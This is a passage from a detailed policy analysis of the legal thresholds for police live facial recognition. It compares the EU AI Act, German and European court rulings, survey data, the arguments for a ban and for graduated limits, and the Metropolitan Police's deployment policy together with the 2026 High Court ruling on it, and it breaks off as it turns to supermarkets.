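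A suspicion threshold corrects a weakness in harm scores, which can rank someone who is probably innocent above someone who is certainly guilty. On the Cambridge index, the man from the earlier example with a 40% chance of being a killer scores 2,190, while a man who has certainly committed an offence with a five-year starting point scores 1,825. If the police could list only people who are more likely guilty than not, the first man would come off the list. That rule may be too strict, since it would also stop the police looking for either of two men when they know only that one of them did it.

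Imminence matters mostly to necessity. In the earlier example, the man who broke a court order to stay away from his former partner had a 30% chance of assaulting her within a month, or a little over 1% on any one day. With a month to act, officers can look for him at a relative's home or wait near the shop where she works. If they learn that he means to attack her this afternoon, the expected harm rises, but so does the chance that every milder method will be too slow.

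### What the AI Act allows

The Act bans the police, and anyone acting for them, from using real-time remote biometric identification in places open to the public, with exceptions. The ban took effect in February 2025. The European Commission's 2021 proposal would have allowed searches for people suspected of any of 32 kinds of offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The European Parliament backed a complete ban in June 2023, but the deal negotiators struck that December departed from it, according to Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU*.

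Article 5 now permits real-time use for three aims, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains in detail:

1. Searching for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing people.
2. Preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack, present or foreseeable.
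3. Finding or identifying a person suspected of an offence that appears in the Act's Annex II and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

Annex II names 16 kinds of offence, including terrorism, murder, grievous bodily injury, rape, kidnapping, child sexual exploitation, trafficking in people, drugs or weapons, sabotage and environmental crime. It omits theft, burglary, fraud and stalking, and covers robbery only if it is organised or armed.

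The people in the earlier examples would fare very differently. Those in the "yes" rows would still need the weighing and authorisation described below.

| Person the police are looking for | Could a search pass the threshold? |
|---|---|
| Man suspected of a stabbing | Yes, if the offence amounts to murder or grievous bodily injury |
| Man with dementia missing from a care home | Yes, and there is no offence or sentence to check |
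| Bicycle thief | No, because theft is not in Annex II |
| Man who broke a court order to stay away from his former partner | No, unless the police can show that an attack is imminent |
| Registered sex offender who has kept to his conditions | No, because he is not a suspect |
| Man who returned after deportation | No, unless he is also a suspect in a listed crime |

The Act also lets the police use the system only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted individual, except where a terrorist attack threatens. Under this rule, the police operating the van in Queen Street, Cardiff, would have had to find a permitted aim for each of the 918 people on its watchlists besides the one serious suspect, or leave them off. Critics writing for the legal site Verfassungsblog think "targeted" is still too vague and could cover people whom nobody formally suspects. The Act does not define how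 strong a suspicion must be either.

If a search passes the threshold, the police and the authorising body must then weigh the harm that would follow without the system against the system's consequences for the rights of everyone concerned. They must consider the seriousness, probability and scale of both, according to the wording reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*. In Edward Bridges's case, the Court of Appeal refused to give the intrusion more weight for affecting more people, but an authority applying Article 5 must take the size of the crowd into account. It can still judge how much weight each extra person adds.

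The list of factors is less complete on the security side. It covers the chance that officers would find the person anyway, because one factor is what would happen without the system. But it omits the chance that the person will walk past the cameras, which has to be considered under the separate requirement that the use be necessary.

A court or an independent administrative authority must authorise each use in advance, and its decision binds the police (Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 35* gives the reasoning). If it is objectively impossible to get permission first, the police may start without it but must apply within 24 hours. They must also have assessed the effect on fundamental rights and registered the system. Two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and a match alone cannot justify an arrest.

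In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines on the ban. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, they warn police against evading it by adding a short artificial delay to the comparison or putting up a sign that says a square is private. They also exclude searches for missing people from the ban in countries that treat these as administrative rather than criminal matters. Ordinary data protection rules apply to those searches instead.

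If police film a crowd and search the footage the next day, the Act treats this as a high-risk use with procedural rules instead of banning it, although the software still measures the face of every passer-by. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, without changing the three aims in Article 5. The Italian rights group Antigone argues that the postponement makes it more important for national lawmakers not to add exemptions of their own.

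### Italy and Sweden

Police cannot rely on any of the three aims until their country passes a law that adopts it, and that law may be narrower than the Act. Italy had passed one by September 2026, after a dispute about how long police could scan and on whose authority. An early draft let a public prosecutor authorise real-time identification for 15 days, renewable for another 15. Padella (2026) objected in *AI Act all'italiana* that a month of scanning is continuous surveillance, although the Act requires use to be strictly limited in time. In urgent cases, police could begin after telling the prosecutor orally, then ask for authorisation within 12 hours.

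One expert who gave evidence to Italy's lower house, the Camera dei deputati (2026), thought that European law did not strictly require a judge to authorise each use but that it would be preferable. Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, Ue* (2026) reports that in late July a Commission spokesperson said the Act clearly prohibits using AI to control where people go in public each day, and that a parliamentary committee postponed its vote.

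The Italian government approved a revised decree on 4 August. Both a prosecutor and a judge now check each use, and police must delete images after seven days and may not build permanent biometric archives (il Giornale, *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale*, 2026). The decree took effect on 30 September (NT+ Diritto, *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale*, 2026), and live use began the next day, according to McConvey's *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* (2026). Swedish police were due to begin live use in Malmö that autumn, according to Gräsberg's *Då införs AI-ansiktsigenkänning i realtid* (2026).

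### The German sliding scale

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ties the threshold to the gravity of the intrusion rather than to a single list of offences. The graver the intrusion, the weightier the interest at stake and the firmer the facts pointing to a danger must be. Legislatures have to write thresholds that follow this rule.

In December 2018 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied the rule to a Bavarian law that let police scan the number plates of passing cars and compare them with lists of wanted vehicles. The system worked much like a facial recognition van and immediately deleted plates that matched nothing. In 2008 the court had held that such a check did not interfere with the rights of drivers whose plates produced no match. It now reversed that view, because the police deliberately include every driver in the search and could not run it otherwise. Police could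 therefore scan plates only for a specific reason and only to protect interests of at least considerable weight. The court found parts of the law unconstitutional because they allowed scanning to avert any danger, however minor the interest at risk.

In February 2023 the court ruled on laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let police use software to search and combine their databases. Such analysis can reveal things about a person that no single record shows, so it can be a serious intrusion in its own right. The judges held that a serious intrusion is allowed only to protect particularly weighty interests, such as life or liberty, and only if there are concrete signs of a danger to them. A legislature can drop that requirement only if it limits the data and the methods so tightly that the intrusion becomes much lighter. The court struck down the Hamburg provision and gave Hesse until the end of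 September to rewrite its own.

The German rule would presumably set a higher threshold for live facial recognition than for number-plate checks, because a face is permanent and identifies a person, while a plate identifies a car and can be replaced. How much higher is uncertain, because "considerable" and "particularly weighty" are matters of degree, much like the grades in Alexy's formula. The German scale has the advantage that a police force faces a lower threshold if it intrudes less. Under the AI Act's offence list, the threshold is the same for a two-hour deployment on a quiet street and a two-week deployment at a station, and the difference between them matters only in the later weighing.

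### Serious crime in EU law

The EU's Court of Justice uses a coarser version of the same idea, in which only serious crime can justify a serious interference but any crime can justify a lesser one. In *Ministerio Fiscal* (2018), Spanish police investigating the robbery of a wallet and a mobile phone wanted the names and addresses of anyone who had activated a SIM card in the stolen phone over 12 days. A magistrate refused because Spanish law generally reserved such data for crimes punishable by more than five years in prison. The Court of Justice held that the interference was not serious, because names and addresses reveal little about someone's private life, so the robbery did not have to count as a serious crime to justify it.

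Under this rule, the first question about a deployment is whether scanning the crowd is a serious interference. If it is, no national law may allow it for ordinary theft, regardless of the AI Act. The Court has not decided whether live facial recognition is a serious interference. But it has treated automated checks of whole populations strictly, as in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), which concerned an EU directive that requires airlines to pass on passenger records for police to screen.

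The directive covered listed offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The judges upheld it but read it narrowly. Because the threshold used the maximum sentence, not the minimum, it could include offences that a country's courts treat as ordinary crime, and national authorities had to exclude those. The judges also required an objective link, even an indirect one, between the crime and air travel. A similar condition for cameras would require a reason to expect the wanted person in the street under surveillance.

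### The protester on the Moscow underground

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, a man facing prison over peaceful protests. Police found pictures of the journey online and identified Glukhin. A week later they stopped him in the underground, apparently with the help of live facial recognition. A court fined him 20,000 roubles (less than €300 at the time) for failing to give notice of a one-man demonstration using a quickly assembled object.

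In *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and free expression. The judges described live facial recognition as particularly intrusive and said it required the highest level of justification. Glukhin had endangered nobody, and Russian law classed what he did as an administrative offence, not a crime. The judges strongly doubted that Russian law was clear enough, but decided the case on necessity.

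The judgment establishes that a peaceful protester's minor offence is below any acceptable threshold, but it does not set a minimum sentence that an offence must carry. The Convention it applies also binds Britain. The judgment does not consider the people around Glukhin, because the judges were assessing what the state had done to the man it was looking for.

### Sentence length as a measure of harm

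A maximum sentence is an easy threshold to look up, but legislators set it for the worst version of an offence, so it is a poor guide to the seriousness of a typical one. Theft carries up to seven years in England, so a four-year rule by itself would allow the police to scan a street for a bicycle thief. The Annex II list prevents this by leaving out theft. A crime harm index avoids part of the problem because it starts from the typical case instead of the maximum.

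The list also covers some minor offenders. Drug trafficking includes both the head of a smuggling ring and a teenager who carries one package for a dealer. If the maximum sentence in their country is four years or more, the police may ask to search for either.

Both tests also leave out people who do a great deal of harm. Common assault in England normally carries at most six months in prison, even if a man has hit the same woman ten times. Stalking that makes the victim fear violence carries up to ten years, but it isn't in Annex II. *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (Gikay, 2026) adds offences that matter mainly because they are frequent, such as damaging buses or threatening passengers. Requiring an offence to pass both the list and the sentence test lets fewer trivial cases through but excludes more harmful ones.

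The Act's four-year threshold depends on the law of the country concerned, so the same conduct could meet it in one member state but not in its neighbour, although the victims suffer equally. A parliament can also bring an offence within the threshold by raising its maximum sentence. Kotov faced a charge that carried up to five years, so he would have counted as a serious criminal by sentence length alone, and only a list of offences would have protected him.

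### What the public accepts

Lawmakers could also look to public opinion when deciding which offences justify a deployment. The Home Office survey cited earlier drew its 3,920 respondents at random from a large panel of people aged 16 and over in England and Wales. They read about a police van scanning passers-by for suspects, then ticked every offence for which they would find this acceptable. They answered the same question about retrospective searches, which start from a picture of a suspect. Gikay's response gives the results by offence.

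| Offence | Live use acceptable | Retrospective use acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 89% | 91% |
| Terrorism | 88% | 91% |
| Sexual violence | 87% | 91% |
| Violent crime causing injury | 84% | 88% |
| Fraud | 57% | 62% |
| Antisocial behaviour | 56% | 61% |

The order matches how serious most people consider these offences, but 56% accepted live use even for antisocial behaviour. The margin of error is about two points, so that is a real majority. Gikay takes the figure as a sign that the public may think live use disproportionate for low-level crime. If a majority is enough, it supports the opposite conclusion, and a threshold set by majority opinion would exclude none of these offences.

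Respondents were also not told how many faces the van would scan, how likely it was to find anyone, or whether officers had tried anything else. This may be why the figures for live and retrospective use differ by at most five points, although only live use scans a whole street. When asked about each technology in general, 81% thought retrospective searches were always or usually acceptable, compared with 59% for live searches for suspects.

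Offence thresholds take no account of place, although place affected public acceptance of live facial recognition as much as crime did. The Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) found that 81% accepted live use at airports, 61% in shopping centres and on high streets, and 37% in residential streets. In areas with a lot of crime, 79% found it always or usually acceptable, compared with 36% in areas with little crime.

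A survey can show whether a law would have public support and where a government would have to explain itself. But majority approval does not make an intrusion proportionate, and neither does a tolerant public in the two-axis model. In this survey, 64% of respondents would accept the cameras at protests, where the rights of a minority are most at stake.

### The case for a complete ban

A complete ban is a threshold that no harm can reach. Any EU country could adopt one, because the AI Act lets member states go further than its own prohibition, as EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* points out. EDRi is a network of digital rights groups, and Amnesty International has campaigned for a ban since 2021 under the slogan Ban the Scan. Their case, put in its strongest order, runs like this:

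1. To find one person, the cameras must measure everyone who passes, and almost all of them are under no suspicion.
2. People who know that the police can identify them in public will give up some lawful activities, including protest.
3. Legal limits loosen over time, because each new use is a small step from one that the law already allows.
4. A later government can turn the same cameras and lists on its opponents.
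5. The resulting loss of freedom would be greater than any harm the cameras prevent.
6. So the law should allow no exceptions.

Nobody disputes the first premise. The Home Office survey gives the second some support. In it, 17% of respondents said they would consider avoiding an area with live facial recognition or spending less time there, and another 4% would avoid it completely. Two thirds said it would make no difference, and 8% would be more willing to go. Respondents were predicting their own behaviour, but even if only some of the fifth who might be deterred followed through, that would be a lot of people.

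Recent experience supports the third premise better than any other. The Metropolitan Police's trial in Stratford in 2018 used a list of 486 names, and by 2025 the force's lists averaged more than 15,000. The Home Office widened its list for ports within three months. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned Pride marches and allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people who took part, which also bears on the fourth premise. Most of this happened where no statute set a threshold, so it is weaker evidence that a fixed threshold would be loosened.

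The two sides disagree mainly about the fifth premise. It requires comparing a small or unknown chance of a very large loss with steady, modest gains, and nobody has good figures for either. Someone could accept this premise and still reject the conclusion. If police know that a man has just abducted a child and taken her into a railway station, a ban forbids them to search for her by facial recognition, and its supporters have to explain why it should.

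Few people seem to believe that being able to walk about unidentified is an absolute right, which would rule out deployment for any offence. Of the 306 respondents who said that the police should never use live facial recognition to find suspects, 54% then accepted it for murder, and only 30% still rejected it for every offence.

The better answer is about trust. Supporters of a ban can admit that the search for the child would be justified and still argue that a law with that exception will soon have others. Parliament could repeal a ban as easily as it could lengthen a list of offences, but a repeal happens in public, with a debate and a vote, while a police force can add a few hundred names to a watchlist without anybody outside the force noticing.

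### The case for incremental limits

Asress Gikay, a law lecturer at Brunel University, argues that campaigners and academics have let imagined futures shape the debate. *Regulating Use by Law Enforcement Authorities of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (Gikay, 2023) opens with *The Capture*, a BBC drama in which the security services fake live camera footage, and notes that Bridges's lawyers also raised the prospect of cameras across the country tracking everyone's movements. The Court of Appeal declined to rule on that scenario because it might arise only in the future. Gikay wants lawmakers to set such scenarios aside too, and to adjust the rules as evidence of actual harm appears. These changes would include national rules on who can go on a watchlist and limits on where, when and in what circumstances police can deploy the technology.

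He adds in his 2026 response that a ban prevents people from gathering the evidence needed to regulate well, such as the two independent bias tests that British police have commissioned. He sees the same pattern in ordinary CCTV, which campaigners once opposed and police now regard as indispensable.

The argument about evidence is only partly convincing. Years of permitted use have produced very little research with a comparison group. One example in the 2023 article is a man who left two rice cookers in a New York subway station. Detectives identified him by facial recognition, but from a recorded image, and the rice cookers were harmless. Waiting for actual harm also has a weakness, because any loss of freedom from cameras on every main street would only appear after they were installed.

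Gikay is no opponent of thresholds, however. He proposes four rules:

1. Searches for vulnerable people and victims need no threshold of harm.
2. Any other deployment must address a serious harm, judged by the offence, its urgency, how often it happens and who its victims are.
3. Offences punishable only by a fine or a short prison term cannot justify a deployment, but police may add people suspected of them to a list whose main purpose is to find serious offenders.
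4. An independent body may allow an exception to the third rule.

These rules handle some cases better than Article 5. The man who broke the court order could qualify under the second rule without proof of an imminent attack, and a run of attacks on bus drivers could count as serious because they were frequent. Gikay's third rule would have ruled out a deployment aimed only at someone like Glukhin.

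But this rule has the same weakness as any mixed watchlist, because a force could add a protester or 400 shoplifting suspects to a list whose stated purpose is to find one murderer. The rule needs the condition discussed earlier, that the police would have sent the van for the serious offenders alone, and someone has to check that they would have. Gikay thinks the present British system, in which a superintendent in the force authorises the deployment, is good enough for most cases.

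## Case-by-case authorisation by British police

No British statute lists the offences that justify live facial recognition. Police forces write their own policies, and a senior officer weighs each deployment against them. The High Court set out the Metropolitan Police's policy at length in 2026, and the judgment shows how an application succeeds and where the seriousness of a crime matters.

The Metropolitan Police adopted the policy on 11 September 2024. It had decided to review the old rules that March, three weeks after officers stopped Shaun Thompson, and later accepted that their unclear wording could make them look more permissive than intended. It then settled Thompson's original claim, so no court ruled on the policy in force when officers stopped him. The 2024 policy is also under review. The force expected to publish an update by March 2026 and says the existing documents apply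 in the meantime.

### Three permitted uses

A deployment must fall within one of three permitted uses and follow the rules on watchlists, images, locations and public notice. An authorising officer must also find it proportionate.

| Permitted use | When it applies | Who may be on the watchlist | Where the cameras may go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime hotspot | A small area ranks in the top quarter of its local command area for crime, or for how fast crime is rising | Local suspects in the types of offence common there; anyone suspected of serious crime; people wanted by the courts; people under certain court orders; offenders whom several agencies supervise to protect the public | The hotspot, or routes into it within about 300 metres |
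| Protective security | The police are protecting critical national infrastructure, or a public event that intelligence suggests faces a threat | People convicted of terrorism offences; suspects in serious crimes or offences that threaten the public; people wanted by the courts; people banned from the site; some others under court orders or supervision | Within about 300 metres, or at the nearest practicable transport access points |
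| Specific intelligence | Intelligence suggests that a particular person is likely to be at a place | Suspects in serious crimes; people wanted by the courts; supervised offenders; missing or vulnerable people; victims of serious crime | That place |

The policy also allows hotspots for missing people, and every missing person the force is looking for goes on the list for those.

The seriousness of the suspected offence limits some of these lists more than others. Suspicion of theft is enough to put someone on the list for a hotspot where theft is common, but not on the list for a search based on specific intelligence, unless a court also wants that person. For example, if officers learn that a shoplifting suspect will visit a market at noon, they may not send a van to scan for him on that ground. If the market is a theft hotspot, however, they may add him to a list of 18,000 people and scan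 the same crowd.

The stabbing suspect from the earlier examples is alleged to have committed a serious crime, but he had only a 20% chance of walking past the van, and the policy requires that he is "likely" to be there. An officer who took "likely" to mean more than an even chance would have to refuse. The same officer could put him on a hotspot list on the other side of London, where his chance of appearing might be one in 1,000. The policy therefore sets a stricter test when the police know more about where someone is.

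In practice, the Metropolitan Police hardly ever uses the targeted category. Its *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists nearly 300 deployments from January to mid-October, about 280 at crime hotspots and 15 at events. None was based on specific intelligence or took place at a missing person hotspot. In *R (Thompson and Carlo)*, the force had presented finding missing people as one of the technology's purposes. In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, the London Assembly member Zoë Garbett (2026) criticises the force for not using it for that purpose.

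The event category can include demonstrations. On 16 May 2026 the force used the cameras in a protest operation for the first time, on a day with two large demonstrations and the FA Cup Final, according to Police Professional's *MPS to deploy facial recognition at protests for first time* (2026). The force recorded one deployment that day, at King's Cross, which scanned about 13,100 people and led to three arrests. The policy directs officers to consider whether cameras would deter protesters, but sets no higher harm level for protests. The Equality and Human Rights Commission told the High Court that protests require a stronger justification than other uses.

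### How a street becomes a hotspot

The force finds its crime hotspots with a fixed grid of hexagons laid over the map of London. Each side is 200 metres long, so a hexagon measures 400 metres from corner to opposite corner and covers about ten hectares. It takes roughly 15,000 of them to cover the city. Chiswick, the force's lead on the technology, told the court that each hexagon receives three scores:

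1. The number of crimes there over three years.
2. The harm those crimes caused, according to the Cambridge Crime Harm Index.
3. The number of days on which crimes happened.

The force then adjusts each hexagon's result for the scores of its neighbours, so that a cluster of robberies just across a boundary still counts.

The three scores can rank hexagons differently. Suppose one hexagon had 1,000 shopliftings on 700 different days, and another had 40 assaults on 38 days. If each shoplifting scores 2 on the index and each assault scores 365, the first hexagon scores higher for the number of crimes and the number of days, but has 2,000 points for harm against 14,600 for the second. Which hexagon counts as hotter depends on how the force weights the scores, and the judgment does not give the weights.

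The threshold depends on how a hexagon ranks for crime rather than how much crime it has. If crime halved in every street in London, the same number of hexagons would qualify. Even a quiet suburb has hotspots, because some hexagons must rank in the top quarter of their own area.

### An application for one afternoon

An officer who wants to use live facial recognition (LFR) cameras fills in the first half of LFR Form 1, and the authorising officer fills in the second. For example, an inspector might apply to send a camera van to a shopping street for six hours on a Saturday. The expected numbers in this example come from a real deployment on Green Street in east London on 6 August 2026, which scanned 20,531 faces against a watchlist of 18,135 names, raised nine alerts and led to five arrests.

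| Step | What the application contains | Does a harm level matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | The street lies in a hexagon that ranks in the top quarter | Yes, for past crimes in the street |
| Main offence types | Theft and violence | No, the types are unranked |
| Watchlist | 18,135 people | Only through the category of "serious crime" |
| Stage 1: would it work? | It should find about nine listed people | No |
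| Stage 2: would something milder do? | No other method can look for 18,135 people | No |
| Stage 3: is the balance fair? | About 20,500 people scanned and five arrested | The officer may consider it |

Stage 1 tests whether the deployment is likely to achieve a policing objective. At a crime hotspot, the only objective the policy allows is to find people on the watchlist. With 18,135 names on the list, a van on almost any busy street will probably find someone, who could be a killer or a person who missed a court hearing.

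Stage 2 rules out a deployment if a less intrusive method could achieve the same objective. A longer watchlist makes this stage easier to pass, because two officers with a photograph can look for one man, but nobody can memorise 18,135 faces. If the objective were to reduce thefts on the street, the inspector would have to explain why a foot patrol could not achieve this.

Nearly all of the assessment therefore takes place at Stage 3. The authorising officer must consider how far the deployment would achieve its objective, how it compares with the alternatives, and how far it would interfere with people's rights. The more serious the interference and the more people it affects, the less likely the deployment is to be proportionate. The policy sets no numerical threshold, so one officer could accept 20,500 scans for five arrests and another could refuse.

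The rule is more useful for comparing deployments. On 23 July 2026, cameras at Oxford Circus scanned 50,465 people in just over six hours and led to four arrests. Four days later, cameras on Deptford High Street scanned 2,871 people in about the same time and also led to four arrests. The police could not have known these results in advance, but earlier deployments at Oxford Circus had led to only two arrests from 41,000 faces in February and four from about 39,000 in April. Under the policy's rule, the July deployment there should have been much harder to justify than the one in Deptford, unless the police expected to find more dangerous people there. The published record doesn't give the offences, so the public cannot check.

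The force therefore scores the harm done by past crimes in the street, but not the harm that people on the watchlist might do. It could apply the Cambridge index, which it already has, to both. The inspector's form would then need an estimate of how many people suspected of grave crimes were likely to appear, which none of its steps now requires.

After approval, a commander on the street must ensure the deployment remains necessary and proportionate, and can stop it at any time, for instance if a demonstration enters the road being monitored.

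### What the High Court decided

Thompson and Silkie Carlo argued that the policy gave officers so much freedom over where to send the cameras that it lacked the quality of law. On 21 April 2026 the High Court dismissed their claim and held that the policy was clear enough to be lawful. It did not decide whether the policy, or any deployment under it, was proportionate, because the claimants did not raise the question. Someone else could still argue that a particular deployment, such as the six hours at Oxford Circus, was excessive.

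The judges distinguished a broad power from an arbitrary one. In *Gillan* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against a terrorism law that let British officers stop and search people on a hunch. Five years later, the UK Supreme Court upheld powers to search for knives because an officer needed evidence to justify using them and had to define the area and period and record the reasons in writing. London's policy seems closer to the knife-search powers.

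London's policy also differs from the South Wales rules that failed in Edward Bridges's case. Those rules left open who could be put on a watchlist and contained no criteria for choosing a location, while London's policy covers both in detail. The judges added that the two are linked, since a local suspect goes on a hotspot's watchlist only for a type of offence common there.

Bridges's lawyers proposed that the police should need a real probability that the people they wanted were nearby, and that only serious criminals should be put on watchlists. Neither court in that case thought these limits were necessary for legality. A clear policy with no minimum harm level can therefore pass the legality test, and only a proportionality challenge could show whether it needs one.

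The link between the list and the place also seems weaker in practice than on paper. The police lawyers accepted that this link does not apply to serious suspects, people wanted by the courts or supervised offenders. From 22 to 25 September 2026 the force used the cameras in eight places, from Oxford Circus to Sutton, with lists of between 18,453 and 18,481 names. It is much more likely that nearly everyone on these lists was the same, though lists of similar size could hold different people. The claimants made a similar point about identical list sizes in 2023 and 2024, but the judges said it concerned how the force applied the policy, which was not the subject of the case.

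Another reason the judges found the policy lawful was that officers must test every deployment for proportionality. The claimants' barrister, Dan Squires, called the policy's section on proportionality a mere statement of the law, but the judges found that it offers practical guidance, such as treating clinics and schools as sensitive. The case did not examine how officers apply this guidance, so the court relied on the test as a safeguard without finding out whether it prevents any deployments. Lord Sumption wrote in a 2019 judgment that judges can decide whether a discretion is too wide only by testing its proportionality.

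The judges said that if a list can locate some people, adding others makes no difference to the intrusion on innocent passers-by. This remark will matter if a proportionality case follows. As with the mixed lists discussed earlier, it does not account for the extra false alerts from a longer list, and it holds only if the police would have sent the van for the shorter list anyway.

The ruling may not settle the question of legality either. The first judges to hear Bridges's case also found the police rules clear enough, but the Court of Appeal overturned that finding.

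### How much of London qualifies

The claimants relied on Martin Utley, a professor of operational research at University College London, to show that the policy hardly limits where cameras can go. His figures differed greatly from Chiswick's.

| Estimate | Crime hotspots | Routes into them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utley, whole area of London | 47% | 38% | 85% |
| Utley, roads and paths only | 52% | 10% | 62% |
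| Chiswick, whole area of London | 25% | not included | 25% |
| Chiswick, parts where cameras could stand | 7.6% | not included | 7.6% |

Part of the gap probably comes from the definition of a hotspot. An area qualifies if it is in the top quarter for either crime or rising crime. Between 25% and 50% of London would qualify, depending on how much the two groups overlap. If the two rankings were unrelated, the figure would be about 44%, close to Utley's 47%. A single ranking would give Chiswick's 25%.

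Chiswick was right that Utley's first figure included back gardens and the Thames, where the police can't put cameras. But 7.6% is misleadingly low, because it excludes houses and rivers from the hotspots but not from the total area of the city. About 30% of hotspot land passed her filter. If the same share of land is usable elsewhere in London, a quarter of the usable space lies in a hotspot. The share of the streets someone walks along that could have cameras is somewhere between a quarter and Utley's 62%.

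The court refused to admit Utley's reports. It held that a policy covering most of a city can be lawful and one covering very little can be unlawful, so the percentage of the city covered did not bear on legality. The reports also did not account for the policy's other limits or measure footfall, although the claimants used them to argue that the police could choose virtually any crowded place. Chiswick pointed out that Tower Bridge and the Tate Modern are crowded but are not crime hotspots. Squires had also accepted that cameras may be justified at a football stadium, which made it harder for him to object to their use in other crowded places.

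The court's reasoning is sound for the question it had to answer, but the same figures would matter a good deal in a proportionality case, because the number of people exposed to the cameras is part of the privacy loss.

### The government's plan

In December 2025 the Home Office asked the public how the law should change. One aim was to make the use of these technologies "demonstrably proportionate to the seriousness of the harm" (Home Office, *Legal framework for using facial recognition in law enforcement*, 2025). The consultation also asked whether some uses should need higher-level approval (techUK, *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework for police use*, 2025). Together, these ideas would have let the seriousness of the harm determine both whether police could deploy the technologies and who had to approve it.

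Ministers replied on 4 November 2026, mainly proposing a statute, a code of practice and a watchdog. The statute will give the police and other public bodies specific powers and duties, and the watchdog will take over and expand the work of the existing oversight bodies, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). If a force breaks the rules, the watchdog could in extreme cases seek a court injunction to stop it using the technology. Every system will need independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. The Home Office said the same day that it was spending £11 million to triple the number of camera vans.

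The government has not set a minimum level of seriousness in its announcement or in the outline of the framework at the start of its full response. Under the announced condition, use must be "intelligence led and proportionate", and officers must believe that wanted people could be present. That belief is a weaker requirement than the real probability that Bridges's lawyers asked for, and it concerns whether people will appear, not how dangerous they are. Seriousness would still count in judging whether a deployment was proportionate, as it can under Stage 3 of London's policy, and the code of practice could still set a minimum.

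William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, called the consultation on live facial recognition a "once-in-a-generation opportunity". His *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation* (2026) asked for a regulator that would turn principles such as necessity into working rules. He responded to the government's plan on 17 November. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that he supports the plan but wants lawmakers to define the safeguards, and that the changes would form part of the Police Reform Bill for England and Wales.

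### Stricter rules and the case for discretion

Other respondents to the consultation wanted the statute to settle more. Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) argues for a closed list of purposes like the EU's, with independent authorisation. Under such a list, the inspector's application would fail unless people suspected only of theft came off the watchlist and there was a permitted purpose for including each remaining person.

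Oswald, McCartney and colleagues (2026), in *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use*, propose three tiers of risk, based on how intrusive a use is and how serious the harm is, with independent approval in advance for the highest. Two of them, Marion Oswald and Muffy Calder, also helped write the framework of fifty questions described earlier. Tiers would suit the London record well, because a van in Deptford and a van at Oxford Circus could face different levels of scrutiny, whereas both now go through the same form.

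Asress Gikay's graduated scheme, described earlier, is close to this. He also wants general rules in statute and the details in secondary legislation, roughly the structure ministers have chosen. The clearest difference is his list of excluded offences. Under his rules, the inspector could keep the shoplifting suspects on the watchlist only if its main purpose was to find serious offenders, and would have to state that purpose.

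Karen Yeung, a professor of law, ethics and informatics at the University of Birmingham, told a House of Lords session that the police should have to justify each name on a watchlist by that person's circumstances, rather than add people by type of crime, according to Computer Weekly's *Met Police to double facial recognition use amid budget cuts*.

London had about seven deployments a week in 2026, and an independent body could read that many forms under these proposals without much trouble. It could not check a watchlist of 18,000 names each time, so Yeung's rule would force the police to use much shorter lists, which may be a point in its favour. The British Transport Police (2026) already normally limit their trial watchlists to people they suspect of being near the deployment. They found nobody on the list among half a million faces in their trial, so a short list may also mean few arrests.

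Police lawyers defended discretion in the High Court by arguing that crime varies too much for rules to anticipate. Anya Proops, for the Metropolitan Police, said the public expects a force to use what it has learned about London, and that a rigid policy would prevent this. The judges agreed that no policy could spell out every reason for choosing one street over another. The judges who first heard Bridges's case had also thought it impractical to fix in advance which offences could put someone on a watchlist.

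The argument for case-by-case authorisation is strongest for people whom a fixed threshold would miss. A man who broke a court order to stay away from his former partner falls outside the EU's list of offences unless an attack is imminent, but London's officers could look for him near her workplace if he was wanted by a court and they had good information that he would be there. Case-by-case decisions can also protect passers-by. An officer may refuse to scan a street for a murder suspect because the cameras would face a clinic, while a rule based only on the offence would allow the scan.

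Discretion protects people only if officers sometimes refuse applications. The force's published record lists the deployments that went ahead but not the applications that officers refused. If it also published the number of refusals, with a one-sentence reason for each, anyone could see whether Stage 3 of the test ever prevents a deployment. This would take the force very little work, and the new code of practice could require it of every force.

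## The test applied to shops and stadiums

London's police need a senior officer's approval before they send out a camera van. But a shop can generally decide for itself to use facial recognition, and a regulator may examine that decision under data protection law months or years later. The ban in the EU's AI Act covers only the police and those acting for them, so European shops and football clubs also come under data protection law. Denmark also requires private operators to get a permit first.

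Private deployments are usually harder to justify than police ones. A shop's watchlist consists mostly of people who have stolen something or threatened staff, so finding one of them tends to prevent less harm than finding a murder suspect. The cameras run whenever the shop is open, so they scan many people. The company also decides for itself whether the benefits justify the loss of privacy, and it profits if theft falls, while the customers who lose privacy have no say.

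A shop has the better case in one respect, because thieves and abusive customers often return to the same place, which raises the appearance probability. According to Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026), repeat offenders committed 58% of the incidents recorded from 2023 to 2025 in the New Zealand supermarkets where the company uses the cameras. A list of people who have caused trouble in one shop is more like a targeted search than like London's lists of 15,000 names.

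### The Foodstuffs supermarkets

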